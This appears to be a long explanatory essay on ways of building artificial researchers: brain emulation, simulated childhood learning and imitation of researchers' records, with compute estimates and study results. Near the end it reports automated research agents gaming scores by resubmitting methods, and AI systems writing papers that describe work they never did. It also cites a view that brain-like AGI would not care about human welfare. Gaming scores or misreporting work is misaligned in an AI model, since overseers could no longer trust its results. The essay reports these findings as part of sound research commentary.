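Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model that only partly controls a simulated fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends the body's sensory input to the brain model, reads the activity of a few selected neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained beforehand to move like a fly, carry out these commands. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the company says the result doesn't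 prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behavior.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The newsletter article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the whole brain and made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further, arguing that even random signals could look like fly behaviour once they pass through such a body.

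Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, wants a different test, in which the model's neurons must fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. For example, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain tracks its heading like a compass, and the emulation's ring should do the same. This is a fair standard because an emulation, unlike a simulation, has to match the internal causes of behavior. But it is hard to apply while nobody can record the activity of every cell in a fly's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no agreed tests.

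A newer map removes one of these gaps. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. By September 2026, people had used it in demonstrations that seemed to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the performance came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the map.

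Other work suggests that copying even a whole brain may not be enough. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's nervous system connects with its body. The map suggests that many local circuits combine to produce behaviour, with less central control than biologists had assumed.

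### Learning and remembering

A simulated researcher would also have to learn. Schons says a viable emulation must include neuroplasticity, the changes in wiring and synapse strength that come with experience. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the report's online summary, defines a "minimal brain emulation" without mentioning it. The definition requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, several cell types and activity at the speed of real spikes. An emulated human brain could meet it without ever forming a lasting memory.

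Such an emulation might keep up a train of thought for a few minutes, since people hold some information in mind through ongoing brain activity, but it couldn't read a paper in the morning and use what it had read in the afternoon.

Existing models have very little of this ability. The Blue Brain Project's model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex includes short-term plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens briefly after use. Shiu's fly model has fixed connections, and Eon says learning is largely missing from its own. Some mouse models learn from recordings while they are being set up, but once they are running, they don't change as a mouse's brain would.

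Learning is harder to model than activity because it is slower. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and an electrode can measure the response. A lasting memory takes hours to form and requires new proteins, and the wiring changes over days and weeks. To work out the rules of learning, researchers would like to see every synapse in a piece of brain before and after the animal learns something, but the only methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue. Small mistakes in the rules could also add up. Drugs, stress and lack of sleep all affect how people learn without changing most of their wiring, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might start as a recognisable person and gradually become a different one.

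Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people and so to represent no particular person. This makes learning even more important, because a generic brain wouldn't have a chemist's knowledge and would have to study chemistry, which requires plasticity. Copying an actual chemist would mean scanning her whole brain, without filling gaps with data from other people.

### Running the model

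Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest kind of model neuron would need 20,000 GPUs (the chips that also run AI), a few petabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations a second. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second is 10,000 times lower, but it is for doing the brain's tasks, not copying its mechanisms.

If Schons's chips are roughly equivalent to H100s, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 1,000 emulated people, compared with 40 million using Carlsmith's figure. At $1.80 per chip per hour, each emulated person would cost $36,000 an hour, or 360 times as much as a $100-an-hour researcher. If chips keep getting 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, they would take 22 years to close that gap.

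Running the model fast is harder still. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain, and the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for signals from one another. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

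Communication delays between chips would rule out the highest speeds imagined for digital people. Detailed simulations often advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step. At 100 times normal speed, each step would have to finish in about one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross a fast network. An emulation at a few times normal speed looks more plausible.

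Developers might avoid both problems by training a smaller neural network to reproduce an emulation's activity, which could take much less computing power. But with little computing power, they could check only that the smaller network matched the original over a few seconds. To find out whether it still thought like the same person after a year, they would have to run the compute-intensive original for a simulated year.

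### How far AI could shorten the work

Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation for about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one for tens of billions by the late 2040s. He allows that costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving as late as the 2090s. He must be assuming that prices will fall, since he puts the human wiring map alone at about $100 billion at today's prices.

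He doubts that AI would speed this up as much as it has sped up programming, because so much of the work is handling tissue. The effect would vary a lot from step to step.

| Step | What AI could take over | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Designing and running microscopes | Building them; fixing, swelling and staining tissue |
| Tracing | Nearly all the proofreading | Very little |
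| Recording | Planning experiments, analysing results | Surgery and waiting for the animal to behave |
| Working out the rules | Fitting models, simulating molecules | Growing neurons and waiting for them to change |
| Running | Writing faster programs | Making enough chips |
| Checking | Comparing the model's activity with an animal's | Watching both for long enough to see them learn |

Even if AI could do all the thinking involved from tomorrow, emulating a human brain would probably take well over a year. Experiments on how neurons learn would have to wait one to three months for human neurons grown in a laboratory to form working synapses. A trial of the whole process on a mouse might take another two months, and skipping it would be unwise because a failed human scan would destroy the brain. Imaging the human brain in three months would take 64,000 of the faster microscopes, at a cost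 of $11 billion to $16 billion. These steps add up to six to eight months if factories have already built the microscopes and everything works the first time. Each failed mouse trial would add two months, and checking for slow changes in memory or personality would add more.

More money could shorten only some of this. Twice as many microscopes would halve the imaging time, but the mouse trials have to come one after another.

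AI might also find a way around the slow steps. It could simulate the molecules in a synapse instead of growing neurons, although such simulations still take a great deal of computing power. A scanner that could image a brain without killing the person would be a bigger advance, but light scatters in tissue and MRI is far too coarse. The estimate of a year or so depends on these problems staying unsolved, which is risky to assume with an AI that can do everything else on the list. However, an AI that good would already be an artificial researcher, so emulation sped up in this way would join the feedback loop late.

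The same reasoning weakens the case for spending heavily on emulation now to have it ready in time. Such an AI could probably work out quickly most of what a few hundred people can work out in the next few years. The exceptions are results that take calendar time no matter who does the work, such as long recordings of mice as they learn, followed by maps of the same animals' brains. Emulation research could even do harm if its findings about how brains learn helped developers build powerful AI sooner, before anybody could emulate a person. This effect is probably small at present because so few people work in the field.

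## Simulating how people learn

An emulation copies a brain that has already learned. Anyone who could reproduce the learning process would not need to scan a brain. They could build a system that knows about as little as a newborn, then raise and educate it until it became a scientist who is not a copy of anyone.

### Turing's child machine

In his paper on the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, Turing (1950) proposed simulating how people learn. He guessed that a program good enough to play the game would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace could finish it in fifty years if they threw nothing away, and he wanted a faster method.

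Alan Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write a program for a child's mind and teach it the rest. He pictured a newborn's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, people could program it, and teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.

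Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, change something and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because mutations are random, while an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can pick a change that will probably fix it.

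Turing also noticed a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher can only signal yes or no, the pupil can't receive more than one bit of information per signal. If a child had to discover a 250-word poem this way, and each word could be any of 10,000, it would take more than 3,000 answers even with perfectly chosen questions, while hearing the poem takes two minutes. Turing concluded that the machine also needs another channel, such as language. Developers of language models have arrived at a similar combination, training a model first on text and later with rewards.

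### The computation in a childhood

Karnofsky's idea of an AI that learns a science from a few examples depends on a brain that is already wired, unlike Turing's blank notebook. A student who learns organic chemistry from one textbook draws on everything she has learned since birth and on whatever evolution built in. An artificial student would also have to get this background from somewhere.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She used the human brain as evidence that it can be done at all. Epoch AI explains that she made six such comparisons, and the cheapest is with one human life. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches full productivity after about a billion seconds, or 32 years, growing up takes

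10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Developers passed that figure years ago. The table uses estimates by Epoch AI, some of them rough. The last column assumes that a brain does 10^17 operations a second, the top of the range Carlsmith found plausible.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Human lifetimes at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 0.2 |
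| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 5 |

Grok 4, from 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would fit the trend. Such a run would use as much computation as 2,500 human lifetimes.

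The computation for one lifetime is also cheap. At $1.80 an hour, an H100 would take sixteen years and cost about $250,000 to do 10^24 operations. So unless the brain does far more than 10^17 operations a second, developers don't lack the computing power to raise an artificial child. They might instead lack a learning method that gets as much out of each experience as a child does, the structure a newborn has from the start, or experience as rich as a child's. The cost estimate doesn't show which of these is missing.

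Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough with the methods of 2020. AI models already needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, and manufactured things tend to cost thousands of times more to make than their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the figure by about a thousand. She still thought this was the wrong comparison and gave it a weight of only about 5 per cent, arguing that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have bought it and made a fortune.

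The largest runs have now reached roughly her thousandfold figure, and the AI models of 2026 can prove famous theorems. That fits the lifetime comparison better than she expected. But these models learned from far more text than anybody could read, so their success is little evidence of whether a machine could learn as a child does.

### What evolution had already done

At the opposite extreme, Cotra counted the computation that produced the newborn brain. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She guessed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any one time, mostly tiny, each doing about 10,000 operations a second. That gives 10^25 operations a second in total, and 10^41 over the whole period.

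This is 10^17 times the figure for one lifetime. The lifetime figure applies if researchers can design a learner about as good as a baby, and the evolutionary figure applies if they have to search for one almost from scratch. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach 10^41 about twenty years after Grok 4, but they would cost more than the world's economic output long before then.

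A deliberate search should need much less computation than Cotra's total because, as Turing pointed out, an experimenter doesn't have to wait for random mutations. But the total leaves out simulating the world the animals lived in, which might take a lot of computation if the search needed a realistic one.

The human genome puts a different limit on what evolution contributed, because every inherited instruction for building a brain has to fit into about 750 megabytes. This suggests that the newborn's structure is compact, but it may still be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password is short but could take centuries to guess.

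Cotra thought developers would most likely get an efficient learner by using ordinary, inefficient training to produce a model that then learns new skills quickly on its own, much like Karnofsky's already wired brain. This training takes more compute when each lesson is longer, because developers can't reward a model for learning something well until it has had time to learn it.

Her example was learning an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person might. She assumed a model with 3 billion parameters that does 10^11 operations for each second of play. By her formula, it would need about 65 billion hour-long lessons, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as was used to train GPT-4. Becoming a scientist takes years, and if each lesson lasted five years, the same calculation would give about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

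There may be ways around this. Small children work for adults' approval and benefit years later, and judges could similarly reward early steps that tend to lead to later success. A long piece of reasoning also consists of short steps, which a model can practise separately. And a model that can learn over an hour might also be able to learn over a month.

The evidence on that last hope is mixed. *Opus Outshines Even Fable* reports that Claude Opus 5 easily ranked first on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI agent learns interactive environments it has never seen. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a model trained on short stretches of text may do worse on long ones.

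### A child's words and a model's

Models need far more language than children do. A child who hears 23,000 words a day, about two and a half hours of steady talk, has heard 100 million by the age of twelve. Microsoft trained its MAI-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, according to Lockwood. A person reading three tokens a second without a break would need more than 300,000 years to finish them.

The child uses more computation per word than a language model does. If her brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 4 × 10^15 for every word she hears by the age of twelve. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens with 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 1.7 × 10^13 per token, some 200 times fewer. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because much of the child's computation goes on seeing, moving and keeping her body running. But it suggests that a model might learn more from less text if it used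 more computation on each sentence.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how far this can go. Since 2023 its organisers have asked teams to train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million on a harder track, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains. Teams may train on the text up to ten times, with no limit on computation.

After the first round, the organisers reported that the winning models had beaten some trained on trillions of words. Many teams had instead tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, which mostly didn't help. In 2025 the winner of the 10-million-word track on standard language tests used an engineering technique unlike how parents teach. It learned by filling in hidden words and, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), changed which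 words were hidden as training went on.

Copying childhood more closely has been harder. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither training on dialogue nor using rewards modelled on child development was enough to make a small model communicate well.

These results show that a model can learn grammar from much less text than most developers use. The tests are mostly about language, so they don't show that a model can learn what a twelve-year-old knows from the language a child hears. Also, only 39 per cent of the first contest's text was the kind of language children meet, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 contest.

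*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes the sharper criticism that when a model sees so little text, what it learns depends mostly on how its designers built it, including its architecture, its training method and the random numbers it starts from. A good score therefore reflects the design more than the text, and doesn't show that children learn in the same way. For someone trying to build an artificial child, this means that the starting structure, which Turing hoped would be slight, matters a great deal.

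### Learning on the job

A scientist also keeps learning after she leaves school. Today's language models mostly don't, because developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Training it further on new material can suddenly overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

People forget too, but gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the brain divides learning between two regions. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in patterns of neurons with little overlap, so one memory doesn't erase another. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly, somewhat like an artificial network in training.

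Researchers disagree about how serious the gap is. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

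Models might not need to change their weights to learn, because they can already learn from their context, the text in front of them while they work. Patel sets out this argument, then rejects it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, and a model might hold six months of experience in its context. At three tokens a second for eight hours a day, that is about eleven million tokens, roughly ten times what many leading models could hold in 2026. A few more years of progress might close that gap.

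Patel objects that a record becomes impractical if it keeps growing with every user and every year. People compress what they learn, which also helps them to generalise. What one copy of a model works out in a session also disappears when the session ends. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to run models for customers, and the models learn almost nothing from this work.

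He also explains why this matters more in some fields than in others. Training works well when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical conditions, such as fixing a broken program. They can't run the same company or fight the same court case a thousand times. He roughly estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do, so they struggle wherever examples are scarce. This is true of much of science, where a chemist, for example, may see a particular reaction fail four times in her career and remember why.

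Google's Nested Learning, one approach to continual learning, divides a network into parts that change at different speeds, so that fast parts handle the immediate context and slow ones keep stable knowledge. Its prototype, Hope, beat a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense. But Gabe Goodhart, an engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said it had not solved forgetting. He added that customers trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day, which a model that kept learning might not.

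The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* reports that in March 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a system that would learn more like a toddler. One part would learn by watching and predicting, and another by trying things out. A third would decide when to switch between them and what to focus on, which engineers now do by hand. Watching teaches the system which events tend to occur together, and acting can show it which ones cause others. The proposal's value depends on whether anyone can build the third part.

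Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has an interest in saying so, but he also thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, which would mean that a cure alone isn't enough.

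### Is the brain's method simple?

If a few general rules account for most human learning, a small group might find them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks something like this will happen. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes expects language models to plateau and a different kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI, to overtake them. It would share the main ingredients of human intelligence, whether researchers got them by studying the brain or discovered the same methods independently.

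He expects it to use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, predicts how well things will turn out. If the result is better than predicted, training makes that choice more likely and raises the prediction. A rise in the critic's prediction from one step to the next also counts as a better result, so the system can learn from each step instead of waiting for the final outcome, as it would have to without a critic.

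*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses an old scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. Most of the feedback loop's bottlenecks depend on progress needing ever more chips. If a childhood's learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, a team that knew the learning method would need very few chips.

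The evidence for simple rules comes partly from anatomy. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that the neocortex has much the same structure throughout, although different areas handle sight, touch and speech. According to *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, this discovery led to the hypothesis that the brain learns mostly with a single algorithm. In people blind from birth, the area that normally processes sight takes part in reading Braille, as we would expect if it could learn either job. People also learn calculus and programming, which natural selection can't have prepared them for.

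According to the opposing view, evolved modularity, the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolution shaped for particular purposes. General learning happens in only some of these mechanisms, if any, and learning in the rest just adjusts what is already there. Babies may start with a sense of what faces look like, how language is organised and how objects move. This would explain why they need so few examples, and anyone who designed a simulated learner without this knowledge would have to supply it through data.

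Both could be partly true. A general learning rule in the cortex would still need other mechanisms to determine what to attend to and what counts as success, and much of what evolved may be those mechanisms. People's ability to learn calculus supports the general rule, but they learn it slowly and mostly badly, while nearly all of them learn to talk.

Cotra's argument about money applies here too. Researchers have looked for better learning methods for decades, and one that was cheap to run would be worth a lot of money. A defender of Byrnes could answer that companies have mostly looked for methods that work well with huge amounts of data. That would explain why they haven't found such a method, but it isn't a reason to think one exists.

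### Bodies, company and apprenticeship

A child learns with a body and among people. Turing thought a machine could start learning without a body like a child's. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow. Her case is weaker evidence than he suggested, because she could see and hear until she was about nineteen months old and could still explore with her hands afterwards.

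Developers could give the machine a simulated body in a simulated world. Sutton and Javed doubt that simulation can go very far, because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, and they call reliance on synthetic data a big mistake. This limit may hardly matter for a mathematician's education, but a biologist has to learn what contaminated cells look like and how hard to press on a pipette, and someone would first have to build those details into the simulator.

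Social interaction is harder to speed up, because a simulated learner running faster than real time would spend most of its time waiting for a human teacher to answer. A language model could answer at once and has been trained on more text than any teacher has read. But the learner would also pick up the model's mistakes, and might become little more than an imitation of it.

Research students also learn as apprentices, by watching for years which projects their supervisors drop and finding out years later whether those decisions were right. Textbooks don't contain this, and a simulated learner would have to wait just as long for the results of new projects. It could, however, read old notebooks and papers in order and predict each outcome before reading it. This would give it decades of such practice in a few weeks, but only for the kinds of work that people wrote down.

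### One education, many researchers

A company could raise a single simulated learner to adulthood, then copy it and train the copies in every field. Suppose the shared upbringing lasts 18 simulated years, and a copy then trains for eight years in each of 1,000 specialities. That makes 8,018 years of learning, compared with 26,000 if each specialist grew up separately. If the simulation takes 10^15 operations a second, a simulated year costs about $8,000 in computing, so all 8,018 years would cost about $64 million. At 10^17 operations a second they would cost $6.4 billion, which the largest AI companies could still afford.

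Simulated researchers who learned as people do could help the feedback loop where present AI is weakest, because they could enter a new subject with little data and keep learning from each experiment. If their learning were stored in weights that developers could combine, one researcher might gain the experience of a thousand laboratories, which no human can do. Combining it without catastrophic forgetting is still an unsolved problem.

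They might also be less like people than the word "child" suggests. A copied human brain would have human motives, but a system that only learned as people do would get its motives from whatever its designers chose to reward. In the scenario Byrnes considers, the resulting superintelligence would not intrinsically care about human welfare unless someone made a technical breakthrough first. He puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 90 per cent.

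Raising simulated researchers from childhood would also slow the loop down at first. At 100 times normal speed, 32 simulated years take nearly four months, and finding out whether a new learning rule produces a better scientist might mean repeating the whole upbringing. Experimenters could drop poor designs early, since simulating the first two years would take only about a week. But the design that looks best at age two may not be best at thirty, and if every generation had to grow up from the beginning, there could be only about three generations a year.

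## Imitating researchers from records of their work

A developer could start from records of researchers' work instead of a brain scan or a simulated childhood. Papers, code, notebooks and messages record what people did in particular situations, and a model that learns to continue those records learns to act somewhat as they would. This approach needs no theory of the brain or new learning method, because AI companies already train models this way.

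### From copying text to rewarding results

Every language model first learns to imitate writers during pretraining, and predicting the next line of a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry. But the model also learns to imitate cranks and beginners, so its developers have to steer it towards better authors, for example by telling it to write as an experienced chemist.

Papers leave out most failed experiments, the ideas researchers soon dropped, and the reasons for dropping them. Developers can fill some of this gap with step-by-step records of expert work, in which each example pairs a situation with what the expert did next. One example might pair a laboratory notebook up to Tuesday evening with the experiment its owner ran on Wednesday.

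This kind of training works less well for long projects. If the imitation has a 1 per cent chance at each step of departing from what the researcher would have done, the chance that it still matches her is 37 per cent after 100 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500. Her records contain few examples of the situations that its mistakes lead to, so it has little to copy when it needs to recover.

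Reinforcement learning depends less on records, because it rewards results. Developers who want the model to stay close to people can subtract a penalty:

training score = reward − α × departure from the imitation

The departure measures how far the model's probabilities for its next action differ from the imitation's, and α (alpha) sets how heavily the departure counts. With the usual measure of departure, the highest-scoring model's probability for each action is the imitation's probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ α), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

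Suppose a researcher would run experiment A nine times out of ten and experiment B otherwise, and B is worth one point more. The trained model picks B 23 per cent of the time with α = 1 and 94 per cent of the time with α = 0.2. An action she would never take has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so a model tied to her habits in this way can never pick that action.

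The system stops being a simulation of her when developers no longer judge its answers by what she would do. While they train it to match her, choosing B where she would have chosen A is an error, but once they reward results, choosing B is an improvement if it works better. This change happens gradually as α falls. A problem that she got wrong makes a good check, because a faithful simulation would get it wrong in the same way. The leading models of 2026 go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, so they are artificial researchers that began as imitations of people in general.

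Imitating one particular researcher would take much more than her papers. Suppose she types 5,000 words of code, notes and messages a day, 250 days a year. Over 20 years she would type 25 million words, too many for most leading models to hold in context, so developers would have to train a model on them. Her words would equal only about a millionth of the text in a training set of 30 trillion tokens, so the result would mostly be a model of people in general, adjusted slightly to imitate her.

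### How faithful simulated people are

Most of the evidence on simulating particular people comes from surveys of the public. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 what each person had said and told it to answer as that person. The table shows how often its answers matched the person's own, which it had not been given, on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

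| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Claude, given age, gender, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
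| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing nothing about the individual is enough to reach 59.3 per cent, and the ceiling is 79.5 per cent because people aren't fully consistent. The best version of Claude covered two thirds of the range between these figures. Facts such as age and politics added almost nothing.

The simulations did worse on the games, which included the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money. With interviews and surveys, the average error was 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.27 that Claude got from basic facts alone. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players were also more rational than the real ones. These results are the less encouraging half of the study for anyone who wants to simulate a researcher, because what she would do matters more for that purpose than the opinions she would express.

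The simulated people also varied less than the real ones, and their attitudes were too consistent with one another. Interviews and surveys removed roughly half of these distortions. A simulated physics department with the same fault would have fewer dissenters than the real one.

Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues got less encouraging results from a larger test of such "digital twins", reported in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They compared people with their twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, and the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. That can't be compared directly with a share of matching answers, but it suggests that success on one survey may not carry over to new kinds of question.

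Developers could use published interviews to imitate well-known scientists. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses interviews to simulate real people, and notes that the field lacks datasets and agreed tests for doing this at scale. Interviews also mostly record what scientists think and remember, and contain few of the small decisions they make each working day.

Another approach is to imitate how people choose in general. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model trained further on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. For people left out of the training, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed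 for the particular experiments.

Centaur also did better than Llama on types of experiment that were not in its training, including logical reasoning. In a game where players choose repeatedly between two uncertain options, it averaged 54.1 points when playing on its own, compared with 52.8 for people. It correctly predicted an opponent's moves 64 per cent of the time when the opponent was human and 35 per cent when it was a computer program. People are also better at predicting other people than at predicting programs.

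Critics doubt that Centaur follows the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the questions with the instruction "Please choose option A", but Centaur often still chose what people had chosen in the original experiment. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares this to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers without understanding the material. The problem won't show in the student's marks if the same tricks work on both the practice questions and the exam.

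Others object to what Binz and colleagues infer from a good fit. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score if only their outputs are scored. Cognitive scientists have pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person.

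Liu and Ding's result matters even to a laboratory that wants good experiments and has no need for software that thinks like a person. Research keeps changing the question, and a model that has only learned which answers usually go with which experiments will fail when the question changes.

### Teams of artificial scientists

Developers can also imitate how researchers organise themselves. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, one AI agent played the principal investigator and others played specialists, such as an immunologist and a computational biologist. The agents held meetings in which one acted as critic, and a human researcher gave occasional directions. The agents set up a process that used AlphaFold and other existing programs to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the coronavirus. People then made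 and tested them in a real laboratory. Two bound better to recent variants and still bound well to the original virus. The agents planned the work and wrote the code, but much of the biological knowledge was in the specialised programs they chose.

Anthropic's automated researchers resemble a human laboratory less closely. In an experiment from April 2026, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies release, and people had chosen both the problem and the way of scoring it.

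Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, repeated this on ten known faults of AI models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. A separate program scored the models, so the agents never had the test questions, and it rejected methods that made the model worse at general tasks.

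For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea both improved on the untrained model and left its general abilities intact.

The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers never learned how their ideas scored and could not revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried the top methods on tests the agents had never worked on, where the methods still beat the untrained models.

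Cost also favours the agents. Each agent used about $4 of AI computing an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 plus the cost of training the small models, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 recorded runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

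Agents do much worse when nobody has reduced the problem to a score. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, set by specialists from American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements. About 114 failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. A system that had learned what papers look like, but little about the work behind them, would fail in this way. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine systems and had the most papers without violations. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases.

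Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Choosing what to try next

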